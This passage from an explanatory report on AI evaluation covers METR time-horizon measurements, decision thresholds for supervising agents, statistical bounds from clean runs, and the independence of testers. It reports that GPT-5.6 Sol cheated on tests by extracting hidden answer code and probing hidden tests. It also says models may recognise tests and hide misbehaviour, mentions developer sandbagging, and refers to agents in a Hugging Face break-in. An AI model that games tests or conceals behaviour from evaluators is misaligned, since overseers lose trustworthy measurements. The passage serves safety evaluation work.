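But the models soon became too capable for the tasks. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Its progress report for February already described the larger set as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so too few remained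 to show the limit of its ability. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with these tasks.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that later took part in the Hugging Face break-in. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put code into its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would score its work. The estimated horizon depended on how METR counted these runs.

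| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable results. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. The usual method gives a narrower interval, but only by assuming that Sol would have failed every task on which it cheated.

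Each treatment suits a different question. Stolen answers should not count when the question is whether Sol can do a long piece of research, but they should count as some of the best evidence in the test when the concern is an agent that gets around its controls.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That conclusion relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

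### Newer measurements

METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks that a computer can mark stayed on an exponential trend.

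METR has also tried measuring AI ability in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is the cheaper choice. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Their estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. This measure has no pass mark that a model could fake reaching, but it covers only one task so far.

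AI models do much worse on real work than their time horizons suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate that they succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tasks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and someone who knows the work may be up to ten times faster. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that the human times come from a small, biased sample, and that the tasks differ from real work in several ways, including that mistakes are rarely penalized.

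Given these criticisms, we can't safely conclude from a 12-hour horizon that a system can do any 12-hour job. The criticisms matter less when the harmful task resembles the test tasks. It is easy to check whether someone has broken into a computer, so METR's tasks may be a better guide to hacking than to choosing a new direction for research.

### The margin for error

The company with the overnight agents still has to decide what failure rate to tolerate. The earlier rule for buying a safeguard, p × L > C, applies here too. C is now the cost of supervising one job, L the loss from a break-in, and p the chance that an unsupervised agent causes one during a job. If supervision would prevent every break-in, the company should supervise when

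p > C / L

If supervision costs 1 and a break-in causes a loss of 50, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. If supervisors would catch only half the break-ins, supervision would prevent an average loss of 25 per break-in, and the threshold would rise to 1/25, or 4%.

Now suppose that the company tests the agent on 50 jobs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

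(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Clean runs | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 150 | Just under 2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Fifty clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate almost three times the limit. The company needs about 150 clean runs, or 236 runs in total if one fails.

A strict margin also produces false alarms. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% is below the threshold, but it would fail at least once in 78% of 150-run tests. If the company accepted 50 clean runs instead, an agent with a failure rate of 3% would pass 22% of the time.

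Counting runs becomes impractical quickly as the possible loss grows. If the loss were a million times the cost of acting, the line would be one in a million, and the company would need about 3 million clean runs to show that the risk was below it. This is one reason to base thresholds for catastrophes on capability. If a model cannot carry out an attack even with expert help, its developer doesn't have to estimate how rarely it would try.

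### When clean runs mislead

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task may not be. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so repeating those tasks gave almost no new information. If the company tested 25 jobs six times each, and the result depended entirely on the job, its 150 runs would amount to 25 independent results, and the upper bound would be 11%.

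More runs also can't correct weak elicitation. A thousand failed attacks by a model with a poor prompt or too few tokens show little about what it could do with a better prompt or more tokens. METR therefore checks whether a model had a large enough token budget before it accepts a failure.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment. METR found Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, since OpenAI had detected and reported similar behaviour. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour.

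GPT-6 Astra's clean record on the test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in could mean either that the model behaves better or that it has learned to recognise such tests. Unannounced checks during real work can help tell which is true. METR thinks that ruling out the second possibility requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not provide.

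### Responses and early warnings

Choosing the response before the test makes it harder to explain away a bad result. Koessler and colleagues argue that limits set in advance help prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. The company also has to choose in advance which number triggers the response, because the best estimate can be below the threshold while the upper bound is above it.

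Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research is a doubling in the pace of development. METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company and, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, estimated that the capabilities of its models were growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic would be just below the threshold under a rule based on the best estimate, but would have to act under a cautious rule based on the upper bound.

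thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had probably crossed its threshold. The baseline could matter too, since Anthropic's definition refers to progress from 2018 to 2024, and so could the choice of measure. Employees using the strongest internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive with it, so a threshold based on reported productivity would have given a very different answer.

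Some responses take months to prepare, so developers also need warning signs below the main threshold. If an ability doubles every d months and the safeguards take m months to build, the warning level should be

warning level = main threshold / 2^(m/d)

Suppose the main threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours and the safeguards take eight months to put in place. If horizons double every four months, the rate Newsroom America gives, the warning should come at 10 hours. At the seven-month rate METR's researchers reported in 2025, it could come at about 18 hours. If the company tests only every four months, it should allow for that delay too, which lowers the 10-hour warning to 5 hours. An early warning may also be easier to measure, since a 10-hour horizon is within the range of METR's tasks, which could not reliably confirm a 40-hour one.

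OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives figures that could serve as warnings that AI is speeding up its own development. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A single average would hide large differences between tasks, since the agents succeeded on 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs and 35% of those that involved launching them. OpenAI wants all AI laboratories to be required to publish such indicators. Publishing them would let outsiders see a threshold coming but would not commit anyone to a response.

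### Who checks the result

Even an independent tester may have to rely on the company for access and for permission to publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence, but readers could not check the reasoning.

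OpenAI had similar powers over the test of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its communications and legal team had to approve METR's report, and the company could have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

An AI company can currently decide how much access an outside tester gets. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts such arrangements with the strict independence standards for bank examiners. Under a stronger threshold, the tester would have a right to see the necessary evidence and publish its verdict, with a narrow exception for trade secrets. The exception would not let the company suppress a finding that it had crossed the threshold.

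### Smooth progress, training to the test and combined abilities

The decision rule does not need a sudden jump in ability, even though any line looks arbitrary if abilities rise smoothly, as it does for general intelligence. The rule puts the line where the expected loss equals the cost of acting, so small mistakes near the line add little loss. With a failure rate of 2.1%, leaving the agent unsupervised loses an average of 1.05 per job, compared with a cost of 1 for supervising it. At 10% the average loss is 5, and a company with no line might not notice how far its losses had risen. The objection that the line is arbitrary is stronger against a drastic response that starts all at once. Several lines with gradually stricter safeguards would reduce that problem.

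Developers may also train their models specifically to do well on the test. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of benchmarks reused questions from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which models are more likely to have seen in training. For a threshold of concern, however, a developer may want a low score. It could make little effort to elicit the model's full abilities, or train the model to fail only on the kinds of task in the test. Koessler and colleagues similarly worry that risk limits could encourage companies to produce artificially low risk estimates.

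Both kinds of gaming are harder when tasks are private and regularly replaced, and when outsiders run the tests. METR keeps many of its tasks private and has removed or changed some that were easy to exploit. These measures don't fully solve the problem, because a developer that trains away every failure its testers find may also be teaching the model to avoid detection.

Separate tests can also miss the danger from a model that combines several moderate abilities. Suppose an attack has four steps, each tested separately with a threshold of 80%, and a model succeeds at each step 70% of the time. The model stays below all four thresholds, yet it would complete the whole attack 24% of the time (0.7⁴). If it could try each step three times, it would pass each step 97% of the time and complete the attack about 90% of the time.

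Bean and colleagues recommend testing the parts of a complex ability separately. This helps explain a result, but it would miss this danger unless someone also tested the whole ability. A threshold therefore needs at least one end-to-end test, with the tools and repeated attempts that a real attacker would have. Such tests are expensive, and they cover only the combinations that someone has thought of. METR's time horizon tests long chains of steps, but each agent works alone, so it would not have measured what roughly 700 agents could do at Hugging Face by sharing their discoveries on a message board.
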